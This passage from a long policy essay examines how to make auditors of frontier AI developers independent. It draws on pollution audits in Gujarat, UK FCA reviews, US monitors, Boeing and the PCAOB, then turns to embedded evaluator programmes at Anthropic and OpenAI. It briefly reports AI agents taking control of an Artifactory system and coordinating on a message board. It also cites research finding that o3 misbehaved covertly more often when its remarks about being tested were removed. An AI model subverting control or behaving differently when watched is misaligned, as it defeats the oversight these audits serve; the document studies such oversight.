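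Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software matches auditors to plants without input from the plants or the regulator, and the plants pay a fixed price. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the effect could weaken if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### How far the result carries to AI

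The conflict of interest is the same in AI, but reform probably wouldn't improve audits by as much. Gujarat's old system was so corrupt that auditors fabricated data. Nothing suggests that the groups now examining AI developers do this. They are more likely to ask gentle questions or give a company the benefit of the doubt, which the experiment didn't measure.

A second team can easily check much of an AI audit. It can confirm that a decision record existed on its stated date, that the auditor read the transcripts it cites, and that a test gives the reported score. A judgement, such as whether a safety committee acted reasonably, cannot be measured again the way an engineering college can repeat a pollution reading. The second team can instead examine the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion. If the two disagree, one of them may be wrong or the evidence may be ambiguous,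 and readers should see both opinions.

Auditors' pay should depend on accuracy only for factual findings. On matters of judgment, an auditor who earned more for agreeing with a second team would try to guess that team's opinion, and the safest guess is the conventional one.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms. But only six companies signed the White House accord, and only a handful of organisations could audit them. If a lottery gave each company a new auditor every year, each auditor would spend much of its time learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books.

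### Skilled persons in British finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can order an outside review of a firm it has concerns about. The reviewer, legally termed a "skilled person", is usually a consultancy, an accountancy practice or a law firm. The FCA always sets the scope of the review, and the firm always pays for it. Either can appoint the reviewer, but the FCA must approve the firm's choice.

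In the year to March 2026 the regulator ordered 31 reviews, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. It appointed the reviewer in 5 of them and let the firm do so in the other 26. Of the 31 reviews, 12 covered financial crime and 4 covered governance, accountability, strategy and culture, where a reviewer has to judge how people made decisions. The 19 reviews completed that year cost an average of £2.5 million, but a simpler one can cost far less. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) lists one at £257,940.

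The FCA therefore usually lets the firm choose the reviewer but always sets the questions itself. OpenAI controlled both in the Hugging Face investigation. If a developer insists on picking its own auditor, British practice suggests that having someone else write the scope would be a reasonable exchange. The FCA can also reject a firm's proposed reviewer and appoint its own, which may discourage firms from proposing a weak one. The figures can't show whether it does, because they don't compare the findings of reviewers chosen by firms with those of reviewers chosen by the FCA.

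### Corporate monitors in the United States

When an American company settles a criminal case, prosecutors sometimes make it accept a monitor, an outsider who checks for a few years whether the company is reforming. The company pays the monitor and nominates candidates for the job, but prosecutors choose who gets it.

Antitrust prosecutors at the US Department of Justice, for example, ask the company to propose three candidates for monitor and give their qualifications. The company must also certify that it will not employ the monitor or become affiliated with them. In the Criminal Division, a standing committee that includes an ethics adviser reviews the candidates and can veto them, under the department's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. Senior officials must then approve the choice, according to the law firm Benesch.

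This division of labour would suit AI, because the developer can use its knowledge of the field to draw up the shortlist, while the authority prevents the developer from hiring its favourite. A developer could still nominate three friendly candidates, so the authority should be able to reject the whole list and add its own names.

The US Department of Justice now looks less favorably on corporate monitors than it used to. Its Criminal Division's current policy, issued in May 2025, introduced limits on monitors' costs and budgets and requires regular meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). Mondaq's *Think Compliance Got Easier?* adds that prosecutors were to impose monitors only when necessary, and that the department was reviewing all existing ones.

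Companies had reason to complain about open-ended bills, and agreeing a budget in advance is sensible. But a capped budget can run out just as the auditor finds something serious, so an AI developer's auditor should be able to ask the appointing body for more money when that happens. The change of policy also shows the risk of letting officials decide whether to appoint an independent examiner, because they may choose not to.

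### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it selected, paid and managed these employees, even though they were acting for the FAA. They had all the access and expertise an auditor needs.

Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.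 The report also cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing also withheld information from the FAA about how powerful the software had become, and an independent reviewer might have missed the same design flaw. Delegation had worked for decades before the MAX, and regulators could hardly do without it. Congress kept it in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the work and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them.

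The nearest equivalent in AI would be a law letting a developer's own safety staff certify its compliance on the state's behalf. Those staff would know the models better than any outsider, but their employer would decide their pay and promotion. Boeing itself benefited from the declining use of monitors in 2025, when prosecutors who had planned to impose one over the MAX case agreed to let it hire a compliance consultant instead.

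### Inspecting the auditors

Random assignment and central payment remove some reasons for an auditor to be lenient, but an auditor can also be careless. American financial auditors answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget, and public companies and brokers pay for it through a levy. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

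Inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits and review part of the work on each. People most often quote the share of these audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's books.

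| Audits inspected | Share with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| Big Four firms, 2023 | 26% |
| Big Four firms, 2024 | 20% |
| Big Four firms, 2025 | 8% |
| Deloitte, 2025 | 5% |
| Ernst & Young, 2025 | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2025 | 9% |
| KPMG, 2025 | 13% |
| BDO, 2025 | 34% |
| Grant Thornton, 2025 | 33% |

The 2025 figures come from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found a deficiency rate of 39 percent in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. The rate is higher for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Established professionals with detailed standards fall short quite often, and an auditor of an AI developer working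 without such standards should expect to as well.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts the latest improvement. The Big Four's rate fell from 20 to 8 percent, but in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced 14 to 17 percent in 2025. He puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. Audit firms can contest a draft report before publication, and Kramer suspects that some of them persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. One of his clues is that the board gave all four reports the same date last year but spread the dates over nine weeks this year. He admits that his explanation is speculative.

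His calculation rules out chance, but not a change in which audits inspectors chose. The PCAOB warns that its selection of audits varies and that results may not be comparable from year to year. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspectors did not become more lenient with all firms, though they could still have favoured the largest ones.

Random samples would settle more of this, but they are small. Of the 64 Deloitte audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025, they chose 48 because of risk and 12 at random. The other 4 went to a team that studies particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Finding no deficiencies in the 12 random audits is weak evidence of a low deficiency rate, because there would be a 28 percent chance of that result even if 10 percent of all Deloitte's audits were deficient.

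By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and then publishes only those that the firm has not fixed to the board's satisfaction. The threat of publication gives the firm a strong reason to act, but in the meantime its clients and their investors may rely on controls that the regulator knows are weak. A year is too long for AI, because a developer may train and release several models in that time. Ninety days would be better, with immediate publication if the weakness casts doubt on a finding about a model in use.

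### Keeping the inspector independent

The House passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had been at Ernst & Young for 40 years. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in the latest inspections, though there is no public evidence that Logothetis influenced that result. A short public statement would have clarified whether he and other former Ernst & Young staff stayed out of decisions about the firm, but Kramer points out that neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has made one.

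Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. He has a point that a few audits are a poor basis for judging a whole firm. But *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech published by the PCAOB, expresses reluctance to abandon reviews of individual audits because they may have done the most to improve quality. An AI supervisor should keep these reviews too, because a firm with an impressive manual can still fail to ask why a developer restarted a test.

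In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August the board planned to close its office for investors' concerns. The board remains a substantial regulator. It has approved a plan running to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

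Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. The PCAOB's recent history suggests some additions. Board members should serve staggered terms, so that one administration can't replace nearly all of them at once. A levy set by formula would be harder to cut than an annual budget. The body should also publish its members' recusals, report random and risk-based results separately, and state how many findings it removed between the draft and final reports, so that readers like Kramer don't have to infer what happened from the reports' dates.

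### Terms for an AI auditor

A workable arrangement for AI would combine several of these models. An appointing body keeps a list of accredited audit teams. The developer can object to a team for a conflict of interest, a lack of competence or poor security, and the body decides whether the objection is sound. It then picks one of the remaining teams at random. It also sets the audit's scope, as the FCA does, after hearing from the developer and from outsiders who have filed challenges.

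Every developer above a size threshold would pay into a common fund, and the body would pay auditors a fee fixed in advance. If an annual audit cost $5 million, well above the average cost of a British review, audits of six developers would cost $30 million. Re-checking might add another $3 million. An equal share would be about 1 percent of revenue for a company at Illinois's threshold of $500 million, so contributions should rise with revenue. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Of the ways to do this, a common fund has the best evidence.

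Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. The disclosure should cover the audit firm and everyone on the team, and include shares, options, consulting fees, grants and free computing, such as the credits that OpenAI gave METR. Disclosure is enough for credits that the work requires, but not for shares, which many former employees of developers hold. A team member with a stake in the audited developer or a direct competitor should sell it or stay off the audit.

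Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, so that they don't audit recent colleagues or a likely future employer. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, whereas California's rule covers only people who come from the company. Twelve months each way would be a reasonable start. The drawback in AI is that the people who best understand a developer's systems have often just left it. A recent employee could still explain those systems to the audit team, as long as other people write the conclusions.

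Each appointment should last three years and not be renewable. The auditor then has time to learn and no reason to seek reappointment. American accounting rules make the partner in charge rotate after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen unsuccessfully supported compulsory auditor rotation. Gujarat's old system shows that rotation does little by itself. Audit firms there had to leave a client after three years, but the next client was also looking for a lenient auditor. Rotation works better if the developer doesn't choose the replacement.

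Only the appointing body should be able to remove the auditor before the term ends, and only for a stated cause, such as a leak, a hidden conflict of interest or a failure to do the work. The developer could ask for removal but would have to submit its evidence. The body should publish its decision and let the auditor respond.

A second team should also re-check a random share of the work. Gujarat's back-checkers could sample from hundreds of plants, but with six AI developers, re-auditing a fifth of the audits would mean about one a year, and most auditors would face at most one re-audit in a three-year term. Sampling findings within every audit makes more sense. Suppose a report rests on 50 factual findings, 5 of them wrong. A second team that checks 10 at random has a 69 percent chance of catching at least one error. If only one finding is wrong, the chance falls to 20 percent, so the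 team should also check a few findings that the main conclusion depends on.

### The shortage of auditors

The most practical objection is that too few people can do this work. A lottery makes little difference if it includes only three organisations and one has a conflict of interest. Strict independence rules would leave even fewer candidates, and a developer could fairly complain about having to accept a team that doesn't understand its systems.

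No single organisation needs every skill, because auditors could subcontract or form consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. An accounting or investigations firm could lead the audit, check records and interview staff, while specialists from a group such as METR or Apollo Research examine the models. Many firms already know how to establish who read a document and when. The lottery could be used for the lead firm, since that role has more candidates, and the appointing body could choose the specialists directly. The specialists would still have to meet the rules on shares and outside income.

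An audit system can also work with only a few firms. Eleven firms carried out all 31 of the British reviews. Large American companies rely mainly on four audit firms, but a regulator will hesitate to ban one when there are so few. A supervisor of AI auditors would face the same difficulty, so it needs penalties short of a ban, such as fines, compulsory retraining, or barring one team leader instead of a whole organisation.

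The supply of auditors also depends on steady demand, because few firms will train people for work that a developer may cancel. A common fund with three-year appointments would give firms a predictable income. Until the field grows, the appointing body could commission one audit of a few important decisions at each developer, and use nomination instead of a lottery where fewer than about four teams are eligible.

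Developers don't need to wait for a new authority. Any of the six companies due to hire an auditor under the White House accord could nominate three candidates, let a panel of outsiders choose one and set the audit's scope, and pay the whole fee in advance into an account that the panel controls. The developer would also have to give up, in the contract, the power to dismiss the auditor, because otherwise it could take back its other concessions.

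## Giving the auditor access

Even an auditor the developer can't dismiss depends on it for evidence, because the developer stores the records, employs the witnesses and knows which files exist. Agreements so far have mostly given outsiders access to models, but an auditor can't find out why OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 by testing a model.

### Evidence about a decision

A decision record gives the official reasons, and its drafts show how those reasons changed. Suppose someone wrote in a July 6 draft that nobody knew how the agents took control of Artifactory, and the final version left this out. An auditor who had read both would know to ask whether someone had found the answer overnight or had cut the sentence because it looked bad.

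Messages show what people knew before they began writing for the official record. At OpenAI, chat logs could show why news of the agents' message board never reached the leaders who handled the July 5 response. Perhaps nobody passed it on, or somebody did and the recipient never opened the message. An auditor can't find the reason in the decision record, because its author can only include what reached them.

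Meeting papers show what information the decision-makers received. An engineer's warning might fill a long chat thread but be missing from the two pages the executives read. Agendas and minutes also show how long the executives discussed the question and which alternatives they were offered.

Test results mislead when the developer shows only some of them. Suppose a model exceeds a risk threshold, but the test has a 20 percent chance of missing this. A developer that runs the test five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one reassuring result. An auditor who sees only that run could check it line by line and find nothing wrong. Developers also discard many results for good reason, such as a broken test, so the auditor needs a log of every run, with the reason for each discard, to tell the difference.

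Interviews reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a phone call or a general understanding that a launch date could not move. The auditor should hold them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn developers that employees may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have not raised with management. They list this among the risks to trade secrets, but hearing such concerns is a large part of why an auditor of decisions holds interviews. Memory is unreliable, and after an accident people tend to remember having had doubts, so interviews work better once the auditor has read the messages.

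The auditor also needs the right to choose what to review. Suppose a developer makes 40 important decisions in a year and 4 of them have bad reasons. If the developer picks ten for review, it can leave out all four, whereas ten picked at random by the auditor have a 70 percent chance of including at least one. To choose, the auditor needs an index of what exists, because it can't request a file it doesn't know about. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood noticed limitations in the first set of transcripts and asked for a fuller one. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure data directly.

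Deep access to the model is still useful for other purposes. An evaluator with "black-box" access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, while "white-box" access also lets the evaluator examine or change the model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains why this matters for models that can tell when someone is testing them. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. An outsider who could only send prompts could not have run that experiment. The result is also a reason to audit decisions, since an executive who relied on the lower figure would have misjudged the model.

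### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that a dishonest company could not fool:

- AAL-1: the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak about the properties of a particular system. Readers should trust the conclusion about as far as they trust that information.
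- AAL-2: the auditor sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. A misleading statement is more likely to come to light, but a determined company could still hide things.
- AAL-3: the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- AAL-4: the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion.

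In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice AAL-1. They recommended that level as a baseline for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They also listed what auditors should receive in proportion to the level, including governance records and staff interviews.

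An audit of the July 7 restart would need at least AAL-2, because the question concerns the company more than any one system. It would not need AAL-4, because most companies that make a bad decision have not forged their records, and an auditor who compares drafts, messages and interviews will usually notice if the accounts don't match.

### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on September 12. That phrase is vague, since a junior engineer at a large company sees very little. Charnock and colleagues define it more usefully as the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior researchers on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend).

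In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining part of the system that monitors its AI agents. This was the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six people, who can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment staff can.

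Anthropic's two other named evaluators are Accenture, a consulting company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads its work. SecureBio's earlier published work followed the older pattern, in which an outsider tests a model remotely.

In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). The table compares the main programmes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.

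| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and what its risk report says about this | Internal tools and systems, the private version of the risk report, other non-public data |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access "comparable to an employee's" |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
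| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, with a view to finding and fixing faults | Models' internal workings |

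METR's work at Anthropic goes furthest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was able to question whether Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, which comes close to auditing a decision. METR's access looks like AAL-2, though the review covered much less than a whole company. The OpenAI pilots look more like AAL-1 with unusually good access to models. METR can at least set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected, and the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

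### Staff, money and disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds for an objection, but OpenAI also decides whether its own objection is sound. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Publishing this gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, and is a sensible protection that every agreement could easily include.

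Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. If the two disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. This route is reasonable for a dispute about a model, but it would work badly for an audit of a release that the committee itself had considered. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns at OpenAI to the same committee, and those at Anthropic to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. They would add a government body for cases that a company's own oversight fails to resolve.

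Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that the payment is a problem. The customer relationship is harder to excuse, because it would remain even under a pooled fund. A consultancy that has built much of its work around a product has reasons to want the product's maker to do well.

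Goodfire's arrangement differs from the other three. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than any audit would, but it is technical help rather than a public assessment. A public assessment begins with a question that outsiders want answered, and the company can't decide afterwards to treat the answer as advice. Apollo, for example, will publish two reports, with its methods and the questions it couldn't assess. It would be clearer if OpenAI described the other three as outside assessors and Goodfire as a skilled helper.

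### The criticism of OpenAI's pilot

The most specific complaints concern contact with staff. Apollo's team can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also called the scopes very narrow. Transluce partly agrees, stating that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

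OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can get formal statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

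Ahmad's description fits the published terms, at least on access to models. Access to unreleased checkpoints and raw reasoning is valuable, and few outsiders had it a year ago. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The argument about standards is weaker, because Altman made his promise without waiting for them, and Anthropic, which had no more standards to follow than OpenAI did, gave METR's team almost the same tools as its own risk staff.

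The rule on unapproved employees does the most damage to an audit of decisions. Someone who wants to tell an assessor that a manager ignored a warning would have to accept that the company will hear of the conversation first. After the dismissals in October, few people at OpenAI are likely to try. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That rule is reasonable in part, since people get things wrong in casual conversation, but requiring independent confirmation would be enough to address that problem. A company's willingness to confirm an embarrassing fact adds little, and Apollo's main protection is that it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

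Giving an auditor access to Slack is harder than the critics allow. Slack contains personal matters, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety, and a company could reasonably refuse to open all of it to outsiders. But an auditor of one decision doesn't need all of it. Suppose 12 people had a part in the restart and each sent 100 messages a day from June 26 to July 8. One person could skim those 15,600 messages in just over a working week, at ten seconds each. An outside lawyer could remove the private ones first.

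### The conditions evaluators want

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would benefit from better terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

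- Independence: the developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Transparency about methods, findings, access and terms, with direct communication to the developer's board.
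- Protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- Access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' data stays off limits.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition because it does business with Anthropic. OpenAI's rules for Apollo fall short of the fifth. Transluce does better on the third condition than on the fifth, since it can publicly describe the limits on its work but has to stay within them.

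The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's separate standard for the terms of an evaluation, as an example of how to document such conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Using the standard makes engagements easier to compare, but a report can fully comply with it even if the developer refused nearly every request.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI uses this method to test four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a single clear case would disprove it. Claims like this are much easier to audit than a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously.

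Apollo wrote the principles for models that might secretly work against their developers, but the method would suit decisions too. For example, an auditor could test the claim about July 7 that "We restarted the tests because we had fixed every flaw we knew of" against the repair log and the responders' messages. The developer would first have to commit to that claim, which is another use for a decision record. Apollo also worries that embedded evaluation will achieve little if the findings don't affect real decisions. An auditor of decisions would be well placed to see whether they do, by checking whether anyone discussed the last evaluator's report before the next training run.

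### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about giving auditors access. A visitor who spends months among researchers will learn things that no document contains, such as how engineers solve a problem or which ideas have failed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators would take such knowledge to rivals. METR works at both companies, so the fear is reasonable even if everyone behaves well. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys for using public models earlier in the year, and that attackers had later probed METR systematically. The loss was minor because the key was for public models, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model would be more serious.

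Working on site removes some of this risk. A remote evaluator needs credentials that are sent over the internet and stored on someone else's network. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment in the company's offices. OpenAI also provides devices for Transluce's staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few of its staff as practical and controls access by role.

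Older fields have found similar precautions workable. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room and gets read-only access to the relevant systems. In patent cases, the other side's experts read secret source code on a secured computer, may not take copies away, and have every inspection logged. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues, who collected these examples, point out that a developer's own employees can often leave directly for a competitor. An evaluator under a strict cooling-off rule may therefore pose less risk than an employee.

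Logging which files an auditor opens protects both sides, and it seems to be used less than it should be. The log can be used to check whether the auditor opened a file that later leaked, or to test a developer's claim that the auditor saw all the relevant evidence. The appointing body should keep a copy, and the developer should not be able to read the log live, because it would reveal what the auditor was investigating.

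Other precautions under discussion would do more harm than good. Reuters reports that the companies considered having employees watch the evaluators as they work. That is tolerable while an evaluator reads source code but would ruin an interview. The companies also considered barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. This rule is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the field has too few qualified groups for that.

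The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence an auditor needs, and no precaution fully solves this problem. For example, a training method that competitors want to copy may also be the reason a model is dangerous. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR had still seen that evidence, so a developer can give an auditor deep access and still restrict what is published. Fear of publicity is therefore a poor reason to deny an auditor access.

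An auditor also needs to see less of what the developer wants to keep secret when reviewing decisions than when reviewing models. To find out who knew about the message board on June 27, an auditor needs names, dates and a few sentences of plain English from messages. The developer can black out the model's design in those messages without removing much that the auditor needs.

Legal risk is the better objection to giving the auditor access. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep that advice confidential in court. A judge may also order a company to hand over an investigator's findings, as happened when Capital One, an American bank, had to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer facing lawsuits, as OpenAI is over Hugging Face, will therefore want to keep lawyers' advice out of an audit. It should be able to, if it lists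 each document it withholds with the date, author and recipients. The auditor would still have access to the facts the lawyers were advising on.

### Decision evidence still out of reach

None of the announced programmes is designed to examine why executives made a particular decision. Anthropic's embedded evaluation comes closest. Anthropic says evaluators can "follow the decisions" about how the company builds and deploys models, but the work it lists for Accenture is testing models and safeguards. Neither company has announced a right for evaluators to read board papers, executives' messages or the drafts of a release decision, or to interview the decision-makers without the company's consent.

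Giving evaluators the same access as internal risk staff, which both the AI Evaluator Forum and Charnock and colleagues ask for, would not fill this gap. Risk staff send their assessments upwards and may never learn what the executives did with them. An auditor of the July 7 restart would need to see both what the responders knew and what the leaders read. What the leaders read is above the access level of the staff these programmes try to match.

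A developer could give an auditor access to that evidence for a few decisions without giving access to the whole company. The auditor would name the decision and the dates. The developer would preserve everything from that period, including chats set to delete automatically. This has to happen first, ideally on the day of an incident. The developer would also supply an index of the documents and the people involved, and the auditor would choose what to read and whom to interview. If the developer refused an item, it would give its reason in writing, and the body that appointed the auditor would rule on the refusal within days.

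## Testing whether the stated reasons match the decision

An auditor who has the drafts, messages and test logs behind a decision can separately check whether the developer's conclusion is true, whether the cited evidence supports it, and whether that reasoning led to the decision.

Three questions need separate answers: whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whether the conclusion is true, and whether the evidence led to the decision. In the invented record for Model M, the company relied on a trial of 120 novices that was too small to prove its point, but the model may still be safe. Whether the trial led to the release depends on facts outside the trial. If the committee had promised customers a March launch and would have gone ahead whatever the result, the trial didn't affect the decision. A developer can also have strong evidence for a true conclusion and act for some other reason.

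Outsiders need to know why a company made a decision mainly so they can predict its next one. A company that released a safe model because the model did well in a trial will probably hold back a model that does badly, but a company that released the same safe model to meet a launch date may not.

### METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey

So far, outside reviewers have mostly checked whether developers' conclusions are true and well supported. The clearest example is METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Models that can do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work, including work on still stronger models. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found that the evidence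 Anthropic gave did not establish it.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 45 percent would have ticked the same box, so even if all 16 had chosen "Unlikely", many of them could still have been worried.

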